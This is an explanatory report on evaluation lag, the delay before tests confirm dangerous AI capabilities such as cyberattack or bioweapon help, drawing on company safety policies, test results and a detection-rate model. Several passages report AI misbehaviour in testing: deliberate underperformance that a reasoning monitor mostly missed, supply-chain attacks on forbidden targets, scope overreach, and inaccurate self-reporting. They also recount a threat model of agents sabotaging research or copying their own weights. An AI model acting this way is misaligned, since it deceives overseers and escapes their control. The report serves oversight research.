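# Acting on early signs of dangerous AI capabilities when test results come late

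## Why test results can arrive after a system is in use

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. A model that refuses every question about dangerous pathogens may still be able to answer them if someone trains the refusals away. Companies use the results to decide how tightly to guard a model, whom to let use it, and whether to continue building a stronger one.

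Test results often come late. By the time they arrive, the company's staff may have used the model for weeks, or the public may already have it. The evaluation lag is the time from when a system in use has a capability to when decision-makers get a test result that shows it. During this lag, decision-makers can act on earlier, weaker evidence, or wait for the result and accept the risk.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies. It was published by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that develops dangerous-capability tests itself. The three threats that come up most often in the policies are help with biological weapons, to which many companies add chemical ones; cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure; and automated AI research, meaning models that speed up AI development by working at the level of a human expert.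 METR's policy director, Christopher Painter, explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that automated research is included because once AI systems can improve AI systems, nobody can say with much confidence what they will be unable to do, so the other threats become hard to rule out as well.

The tests vary widely. According to METR, the AI company Anthropic assessed the biological risk of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by running trials of how much it helped novices, having it try to automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on an open-source benchmark. The trials take longer than the benchmark because they need people, while the benchmark needs only a computer.

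### Danger thresholds and what they trigger

A danger threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards or a halt should follow. The companies' policies have an if-then form, in which a model's having a given capability means the company must have a given protection in place. Painter says the underlying question for a developer is which abilities its models could show that it is unprepared to handle safely today. His standard example is a model that can guide an unsophisticated novice through developing a biological weapon. The company would then need strong assurance that the model refuses such requests, and enough security to stop anyone from stealing the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and training the refusals out of them. A company that cannot yet provide these protections stops advancing the model's capabilities until it can.

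OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can help people with only basic relevant training create a known threat, and that help is meaningful compared with what the tools of 2021 offered. In cyberattack, a model reaches Critical if, roughly, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged a model to have reached that level for the first time in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

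People who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on a policy of this form, which is part of its appeal. Painter argues that someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away has no reason to object, because if they are right, the conditions never come true and the company never has to act. He also reports that writing such a policy leads companies to hire and spend on security earlier than they otherwise would.

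Companies also keep changing their safety rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and safety roadmaps, and in April it added that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026). By August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

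An if-then rule protects people only when someone establishes in time that its condition has been met. For automated AI research, that is already difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than the company would like. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold that a model reaches when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that progress runs substantially faster than its historical rate. Taken literally, Google DeepMind can confirm that a model has reached this threshold only after the model has been used in this way.

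### From training to later upgrades

A model passes through several stages, and opportunities for harm start before its public release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the first stage, training, into two parts. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model gains broad knowledge from enormous amounts of data. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. No customer has used the model yet, but its weights exist and a thief could copy them.

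The next stage is internal deployment, when a company uses its own model before or without releasing it publicly. Employees use the model for practical work, which at an AI company includes building the next model. Testing for dangerous capabilities may begin during training and continue through this period, but the deadline for completing it can fall after internal use begins. Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but its policy sets no such deadline for use by staff. Testing is also risky because the tester has to give a powerful model tools and something to attack. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI pointed to the risks of internal development and testing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

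Some companies next open the model to a small group of trusted testers or customers. Google DeepMind may skip its assessment for a limited release like this if its governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable. After public release, anyone with an account can try to misuse the model. A company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights. Upgrades after release (more training, new tools, longer computation per answer) change what the model can do.

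METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders before its developer releases it. Criminals or spies may steal the model, or employees may misuse it for ideological or practical reasons without anyone outside knowing. AI agents, meaning models that act on their own over many steps, may also pursue goals that nobody intended. They could sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside machines, even during training. The usual testing before sale comes in time for products such as cars, children's toys and medical devices because the main danger falls on the customer. METR considers research on dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology a better comparison for AI, since society demands strong security there long before anyone deploys anything.

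According to METR, a company can end the danger from outside users by withdrawing a model, and the danger from internal use by stopping that use. But once the model is trained, the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the weights, even if it never trains another model. METR considers testing before release probably necessary but insufficient. It asks companies to also forecast what their next models will be able to do, test before widespread internal use at the latest, guard and monitor models inside the company, and tell the public more about models they have not released.

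Company practice has since moved some way towards this. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and has a section on review before internal deployment. Both documents are the companies' own accounts of their procedures. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. Google DeepMind and METR therefore disagree directly about how far to trust a company's staff. They are closer on automated AI research, where Google DeepMind extends its safeguards to high-risk internal use.

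### What testing everything first would leave open

Even if a company finished every test before any employee used its model, it would not know the model's limits, because tests put only a lower bound on capability. A model that fails a task may succeed with different prompts, better tools or more computing time. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it is easy to do too little of it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated the model. Google DeepMind allows in its tests for the possibility that other people will put much more effort into eliciting a capability than the company did.

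Painter distinguishes between exploring what a model can do and giving it harder and harder tasks until it begins to fail. Companies' published results tend to blur the two. Only the second can support a claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, and such claims are getting harder to make as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

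Tests can also overstate what a system can do. The same experts describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems that perform impressively on tests often do worse at real work. A high score on a set of biology questions therefore proves that the model can answer those questions, but not that it can help a novice make a weapon.

A model can also become more capable after it is tested. Bengio and colleagues find that more of the recent gains have come from work done after pre-training, and some of that work needs no change to the model. A developer or customer can give the model more computing power for each answer, or add software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, remember and use tools. Google DeepMind tries to anticipate such additions in its tests. It also reassesses a new version if the version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case for calling the model's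 risks acceptable, but this requires someone to notice the gain first.

### Early signs and the evidence dilemma

An invented case illustrates the choice between acting early and waiting. A company has set its danger threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network with no human help. Its staff start using a new model on 1 March. On 10 April, the company learns that the model broke into a realistic copy of such a network in a full trial. This is a confirmed result, a test outcome that directly shows whether the capability of concern is present. The evaluation lag, from first use to confirmed result, was forty days.

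But the company had some warning. In February it already knew that the model had taken far more computing power to train than its predecessor and could solve most of a set of simpler hacking exercises. These are leading indicators, measurements available before a capability is confirmed and thought to predict it. The capability was present, so the company's failure to act on them was a miss. If it had locked the model down in February and the model had lacked the capability, the lockdown would have been a false alarm. The company might never have learned that the alarm was false, because a failed break-in is only weak evidence that a better-equipped attempt would also fail.

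On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It did not conclude that the model had reached that level until 1 September, after more tests. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic went further in November and declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met, based on what it expected from future models.

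Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues had no mandate to recommend policies and do not say which error is worse, and governments and researchers remain divided on this. They do report that in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, several developers released the models with additional safeguards.

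## How long the delay is and how gaps in testing lengthen it

In the invented case of the corporate network, forty days passed between first use and confirmed result. A real evaluation lag combines several delays. Someone has to build a test hard enough to reveal the capability, get access to the model, run the test, interpret the results, and publish them or report them to whoever is in charge, who then has to decide what to do. Most of these steps take days or weeks, but building the test can take months, and a tester who starts too late cannot make up the time.

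### Where the time goes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September, succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The announcement came 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's rollout began. If AISI had started building the network only then, it would not have been ready until February 2027.

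Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network in April and has since built a series of harder ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. METR measures time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate (usually half). It enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but a month later it said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer ones. OpenAI retired the tests it had used for the High level of hacking ability because models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

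*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* gives an idea of what testers can do with a benchmark once models score near the maximum on it. Outside researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks that measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 had saturated four. The researchers had to add ten imaginary benchmarks to the data to get even a rough estimate of Astra's time horizon.

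Before release, outside testers also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, states that Apollo Research had three days for testing. Apollo looks for deception and sabotage rather than capabilities, but a capability test would face the same problem. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. AISI also had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

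METR describes the rest of the work on the page where it posts its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first tries the model on a small set of tasks to find suitable tools and settings, then launches six attempts at every task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. These should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need fixing, and METR has to restart. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the model got its score by a trick. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Harder tests also take longer to run. GPT-6 Astra's median time to break into Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve such runs would take three weeks one after another, though a tester with enough copies of the network can run them side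 by side.

The way a developer analyzes a test run can change whether the result counts as a sign of danger. One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the company treats a score of 80%, the experts' consensus result, as a sign of danger. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI rescored the same run and counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%.

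A finding can also look harmless at first. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access but kept testing after the release and found two security flaws. CAISI initially thought that no attacker could use them, but after further analysis it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. These were flaws in a product rather than capabilities of a model, but a tester who finds only part of a dangerous capability can dismiss it in the same way.

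Evaluators sometimes wait for a model's release before publishing results. METR publishes a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. Published figures may still change. METR posted its result for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, and on 3 March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions nineteen days after release because it had configured the test wrongly.

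### What developers know before outsiders do

A developer may know about a test result well before the tester publishes it. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested whether it would attack forbidden targets in a simulation of the software world. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covered it a day later. But OpenAI's system card had already described AISI's findings on 3 September, though the launch announcement left them out, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out. OpenAI therefore knew about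 the findings before the rollout, and outsiders could have learned of them that day by reading the system card, which is very long.

The table below shows the time from a model's release or announcement to the publication of a result. Most of the publication dates come from METR's log. Release months come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the exact dates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from *Over eight months of progress in two*. The interval is a range where a row gives only the month of release.

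| Model | Released or announced | Test | Result published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | METR time horizon | 19 December 2025 | 19 to 48 days after |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | METR time horizon | 4 February 2026 | 35 to 65 days after |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | METR time horizon | 20 February 2026 | 15 days after |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | METR time horizon | 15 April 2026 | 46 to 73 days after |
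| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | METR time horizon, measured in March | 8 May 2026 | 31 days after |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | METR assessment | 26 June 2026 | 13 days before |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | AISI simulated supply-chain attacks | 3 September (OpenAI's summary), 28 September (AISI's report) | same day, 25 days after |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | AISI Zero Energy network | 1 December 2026 | 89 days after |

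Outsiders have typically waited two to ten weeks after a model appears for an independent measurement of it. With Claude Mythos Preview, most of that wait came after the test. METR measured an early version in March, before Anthropic had announced the model, and the result became public five to ten weeks later.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the order can be reversed. METR also assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it in November 2025, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company's head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in reporting accurately on its own work, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. These shortcomings concern the model's tendencies rather than its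 capabilities, but the case shows that a company can get a test result in time to stop a launch.

The table does not show when employees started using each model, so little can be inferred from it about the developer's own lag. In Astra's case, OpenAI was already using the model internally when it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level, and it paused the workloads that did not meet its new safeguards. If Astra had the capability all along, OpenAI's evaluation lag lasted at least 25 days, from its warning on 7 August to its conclusion on 1 September, with tightened controls in place during that time.

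During those 25 days, OpenAI could at least use its own experts' work, but outsiders had to wait until launch for details. The independent evidence in the system card was mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges the security firm Irregular had set in breaking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result in December by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Zero Energy also has weaknesses, since AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, but it was the first public result from a government tester in which Astra got through a hardened network on its own.

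The table also leaves out every measurement that never arrived, so an average of its intervals would make the delay look shorter than it is. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon. Another tester may still examine a model that METR skips. AISI, for example, reported on GPT-5.5's hacking ability on 30 April, according to Digital Today. But when Metavert read METR's page on 6 October, the last update logged there was still from 8 May.

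### Capability that testers find later

The delay described so far ends at the first good test, but later work on the same model can lead to another. If better elicitation reveals an ability the model had all along, that delay began when the model was first used. If new tools or further training added the ability, it began on the day of the upgrade.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the size of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five kinds of published techniques: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating new training data. Because these techniques help with different tasks and are hard to compare directly, they expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute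 to get the same improvement on a benchmark. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than five, and some more than twenty. The further training involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

Suppose a company's next model will use five times the computing power of its current one. A technique with a gain of five would raise the current model's benchmark score to the next one's, for a tiny fraction of the price and without a training run that might prompt new tests. Davidson and colleagues add that many people could develop such techniques, which makes them hard to govern.

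These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to a dangerous task. They are also old, and developers have since built some of the techniques into their models. For example, OpenAI now trains its models to reason at length before they answer, so testers no longer have to prompt them to do so.

More recent tests show that results still depend on time and effort. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working together and experts who supervised but gave no hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but only against a version that turned out to lack some of the browser's protections. OpenAI then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. If the testers had stopped after the first success, they would have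 had no evidence about the browser that people use. AISI also says that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms of its own accord. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to.

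*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that how much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse by criminals, testers only have to elicit more from the model than criminals could. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, while the public gets a monitored one. For a model that causes harm on its own, testers have to get close to the true limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify claiming to have done so.

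### A mathematical model of gaps in testing

A sparse set of tests would cause a delay even with instant access and perfect analysts. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) set out to calculate how long this delay would be in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*.

They measure danger on a single scale, where $y$ is a level. An AI system has a true level $y_t$, which rises over time and which nobody can see. The testers have tests for different levels, and the tests' sensitivity, $r(y)$, is the rate at which they detect danger around level $y$ when the system is capable of it. A test for a level above the true one never detects anything. The testers' estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which any test detects something.

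To see how far the estimate can fall behind, take some level $\hat{y}$ below the true one and cut the stretch between them into thin slices. In a slice of width $du$, the tests have a chance $r(u)\,du$ of detecting the system. The estimate ends up at or below $\hat{y}$ only if the tests miss in every slice above it, so the chances of missing have to be multiplied together. As the slices get thinner, the product becomes

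$$F(\hat{y}) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat{y}}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If the sensitivity is a constant $k$, the chance of missing everything over a stretch of length $d$ is simply $e^{-kd}$.

Bova and colleagues use an example with a scale from 0 to 10, a danger threshold at 5, and a true level that rises by 1 at each step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. They give the sensitivities only in charts, but values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce all the results they report. One step after the true level crosses the threshold, when it is 6, the more sensitive tests have an 86% chance of having detected the crossing ($1 - e^{-2}$), and the less sensitive tests have a 39% chance ($1 - e^{-0.5}$).

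In a second version of the example, the testers have run out of money or ideas for testing the most severe dangers, and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The weak tests can then detect the crossing over one level of the scale at sensitivity 0.5 and four levels at 0.1, so they miss it altogether with probability $e^{-0.5-0.4}$, or 41%.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Expected lag, if they detect the crossing | Chance of missing it up to level 10 |
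|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 steps | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 steps | 8% |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | just under 0.5 steps | 9% |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 1.27 steps | 41% |

The weak tests appear faster after they get worse. Their expected lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the average covers only the crossings they detect. They now never catch many of the crossings they would have caught late, so those drop out of the average. The same thing happens in the table of real dates, where there is no interval for a model that METR never measured.

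Bova and colleagues identify two kinds of failure from examples like these. In one, the estimate falls behind the true level, and the gap grows quickly once systems outgrow the tests. With the weak tests in the last row, a system at level 6 would get an estimate of about 4.1 on average, and a system at level 10 about 5.4. Because the estimate rises by little more than one level while the danger rises by four, anyone watching the estimates would think progress had slowed.

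The other failure is a late alarm, which happens when testers concentrate on levels below the threshold and neglect those above it. A system has usually gone some way past the threshold before a test detects the crossing, so the length of the delay depends on the tests just above the threshold. The problem is worse when the threshold itself is in the poorly tested region. With the threshold at level 8, for instance, either set of tests would miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

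Putting all the testing effort into the most severe levels doesn't work either. When Bova and colleagues reverse the sensitivities, so that the tests detect little below level 6 but work well above it, the expected lag grows by about one step and there is hardly any warning beforehand. At the moment of crossing, a system truly at level 5 would appear on average to be at about level 1. They recommend splitting a testing budget between the levels that systems seem to have reached and the more severe ones. AISI has done something similar by building a series of harder networks ahead of the models. But both Astra models have now broken into Zero Energy in every run they finished, so AISI needs a harder network to find out how much further they could go.

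Competition makes the gap worse. In one of the simulations, developers pay for good tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing early grow. The estimates initially become more accurate because the early tests cover the levels that systems are reaching. Then systems advance beyond the levels covered by the last well-funded tests, and the estimates have a large error just beyond the threshold. Bova and colleagues point out that by then society might believe it understands the dangers well. They also describe a failure that no test can fix: people facing a deadline dismiss an early warning as a false positive and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

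### How far the model can be trusted

The hardest assumption to defend is that danger can be measured on a single scale. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. But SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on one biology test (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on another (61.6% against 67.6%). No single number could describe that change. One could apply the mathematics to each threat separately, but Bova and colleagues think the greatest risks come from combinations, such as long-term planning together with deception, and they leave how to handle these to later work.

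They also assume no false positives, though they admit that real tests have them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, it failed with the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated for this reason. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.

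Such errors matter more here than in most estimates because the testers take the highest level that any test suggests. Suppose they run twenty independent tests for dangers that a system does not have, and each has a 2% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them raises the estimate is 33%, and it grows with every test they add. In practice, then, more testing produces more false alarms, which take time to check, although in Bova and colleagues' mathematical model more testing can only help.

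The formula multiplies the tests' chances of missing, which assumes that they fail independently. Tests often fail together, for example when the testers use poor scaffolding throughout or the system deliberately underperforms. By the formula, the sensitive tests in the example miss the crossing less than once in ten thousand times. If there is a 5% chance that something has spoiled all of them, the true figure is about 5%, and adding more tests of the same kind will not lower it. The calculated risk of a miss is therefore probably too low for the systems that testers worry about most.

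Barnett and Thiergart warn that nobody can rule out a sharp jump in danger, and that testers will catch a warning sign only if they test often enough and the gap between the sign and the danger is wide enough. If one system is at level 4 and its successor is at level 8, the successor is already three levels past the threshold, and the weak tests with the drop at level 6 have only a 50% chance of detecting that it has crossed.

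A "step" in the example is also an amount of progress, not a length of time. The mathematical model assumes that testing takes no time, so the weeks METR spends running and checking tests add to any lag the model predicts. Nobody can yet put real numbers into it either. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo and found that pass rates on tasks do not translate into a sensitivity. They say testers would need additional experiments on how well calibrated each of their measures is to get one.

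## Training compute and prediction error as early triggers

Training compute and prediction error are both available before any tester gets access to a model. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. During the run, the developer can measure prediction error, meaning how badly the model guesses the next piece of text. Neither measure requires someone to first invent a test for the right danger, which is a large advantage because testers often fall behind. But neither directly measures abilities in areas like hacking or biology, so they work as leading indicators only if they correlate with such abilities.

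Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A planner can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. A company with 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will pass 10^25 operations after about three days and 10^26 after 29. Outsiders who know a model's size can use a rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of parameters (learned numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (chunks of text, often short words, that the model reads and predicts) and then by six. This gives an estimate of about 3.6 × 10^25 operations for training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

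### What scaling laws predict

Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, showed with colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that prediction error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the relationship a widely used form in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

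$L$ is the prediction error, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The last two terms are the error from having too small a model and too little text, and both shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has an error of 1.94. Using ten times as many of each takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the error only to 1.81.

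Developers can use such laws to forecast error very accurately. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error on the company's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4.

Scaling laws don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given prediction error. The GPT-4 report gives the example of hindsight neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Models had been getting worse at the task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

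Smooth improvement in prediction can also produce a sudden jump in ability. Suppose an attack takes twenty steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring like this and disappear when researchers give partial credit. Partial credit may help a forecaster, but the danger still jumps, because a break-in succeeds only if every step does. The forecaster would also need to know how prediction error translates into success at each step, which no scaling law provides.

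### Compute thresholds as a first filter

Lawmakers have nevertheless used training compute as a legal threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good answers) towards the total. Crossing either threshold creates legal duties for the developer but does not establish that the model is dangerous.

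Heim and Koessler make the case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute correlates with capability, and a regulator can measure it early and have outsiders verify it. They concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they want it used only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments should then determine what protections a model needs. A false alarm does little harm under this arrangement, because the developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork and testing but doesn't have to stop work. A miss is worse, because a dangerous model may then get no scrutiny at all.

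Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere at the time, expects compute thresholds to miss many dangerous models. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, training on another model's outputs and longer computation per answer all raise ability without a matching increase in training compute, and small models regularly outperform larger, older ones. A fixed threshold in a statute therefore goes out of date. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

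GPT-5 is a good test of the disagreement. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released half a year earlier. OpenAI hasn't published the figures. It had found that it could get more for its money from reinforcement learning on a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 150 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of that index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. For OpenAI's o1 and o3, scores on the two versions differ by at most about two points, so the 13-point gap is probably real. Ranking GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

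Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that the reversal at OpenAI was part of a pattern rather than a quirk of its schedule. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, often far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above that number. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June.

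These statements support Hooker's view of California's threshold. They are weaker evidence against using a threshold as a filter, since Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the thresholds. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and easier to adjust. The European Commission can amend it as algorithms improve, and can designate a model that falls below it. The EU also counts more of the compute behind a model. The Act's recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so a model's legal total can be well above the figure for the training run alone.

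### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

If algorithms are improving faster than compute is growing, a developer could track prediction error, which measures what the two achieve together. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026, proposes using prediction error to compare developers and set shared limits. The essay also gives the prediction error of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, data that AI companies normally keep secret.

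The measure is log-perplexity. To calculate it, OpenAI gives a model text that it kept out of the training data, records the probability $p_i$ that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI takes the measurement on the base model, meaning the model after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

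Pachocki argues that AI development is simpler than it looks from outside. A company trains a very large predictor, and everything after that, from prompting to reinforcement learning, draws out abilities the predictor already has. He thinks surprising new abilities arise mainly through progress in prediction. That progress also stays measurable when benchmarks saturate. Nobody would learn much by giving GPT-2 a modern benchmark, but its prediction error would still be informative.

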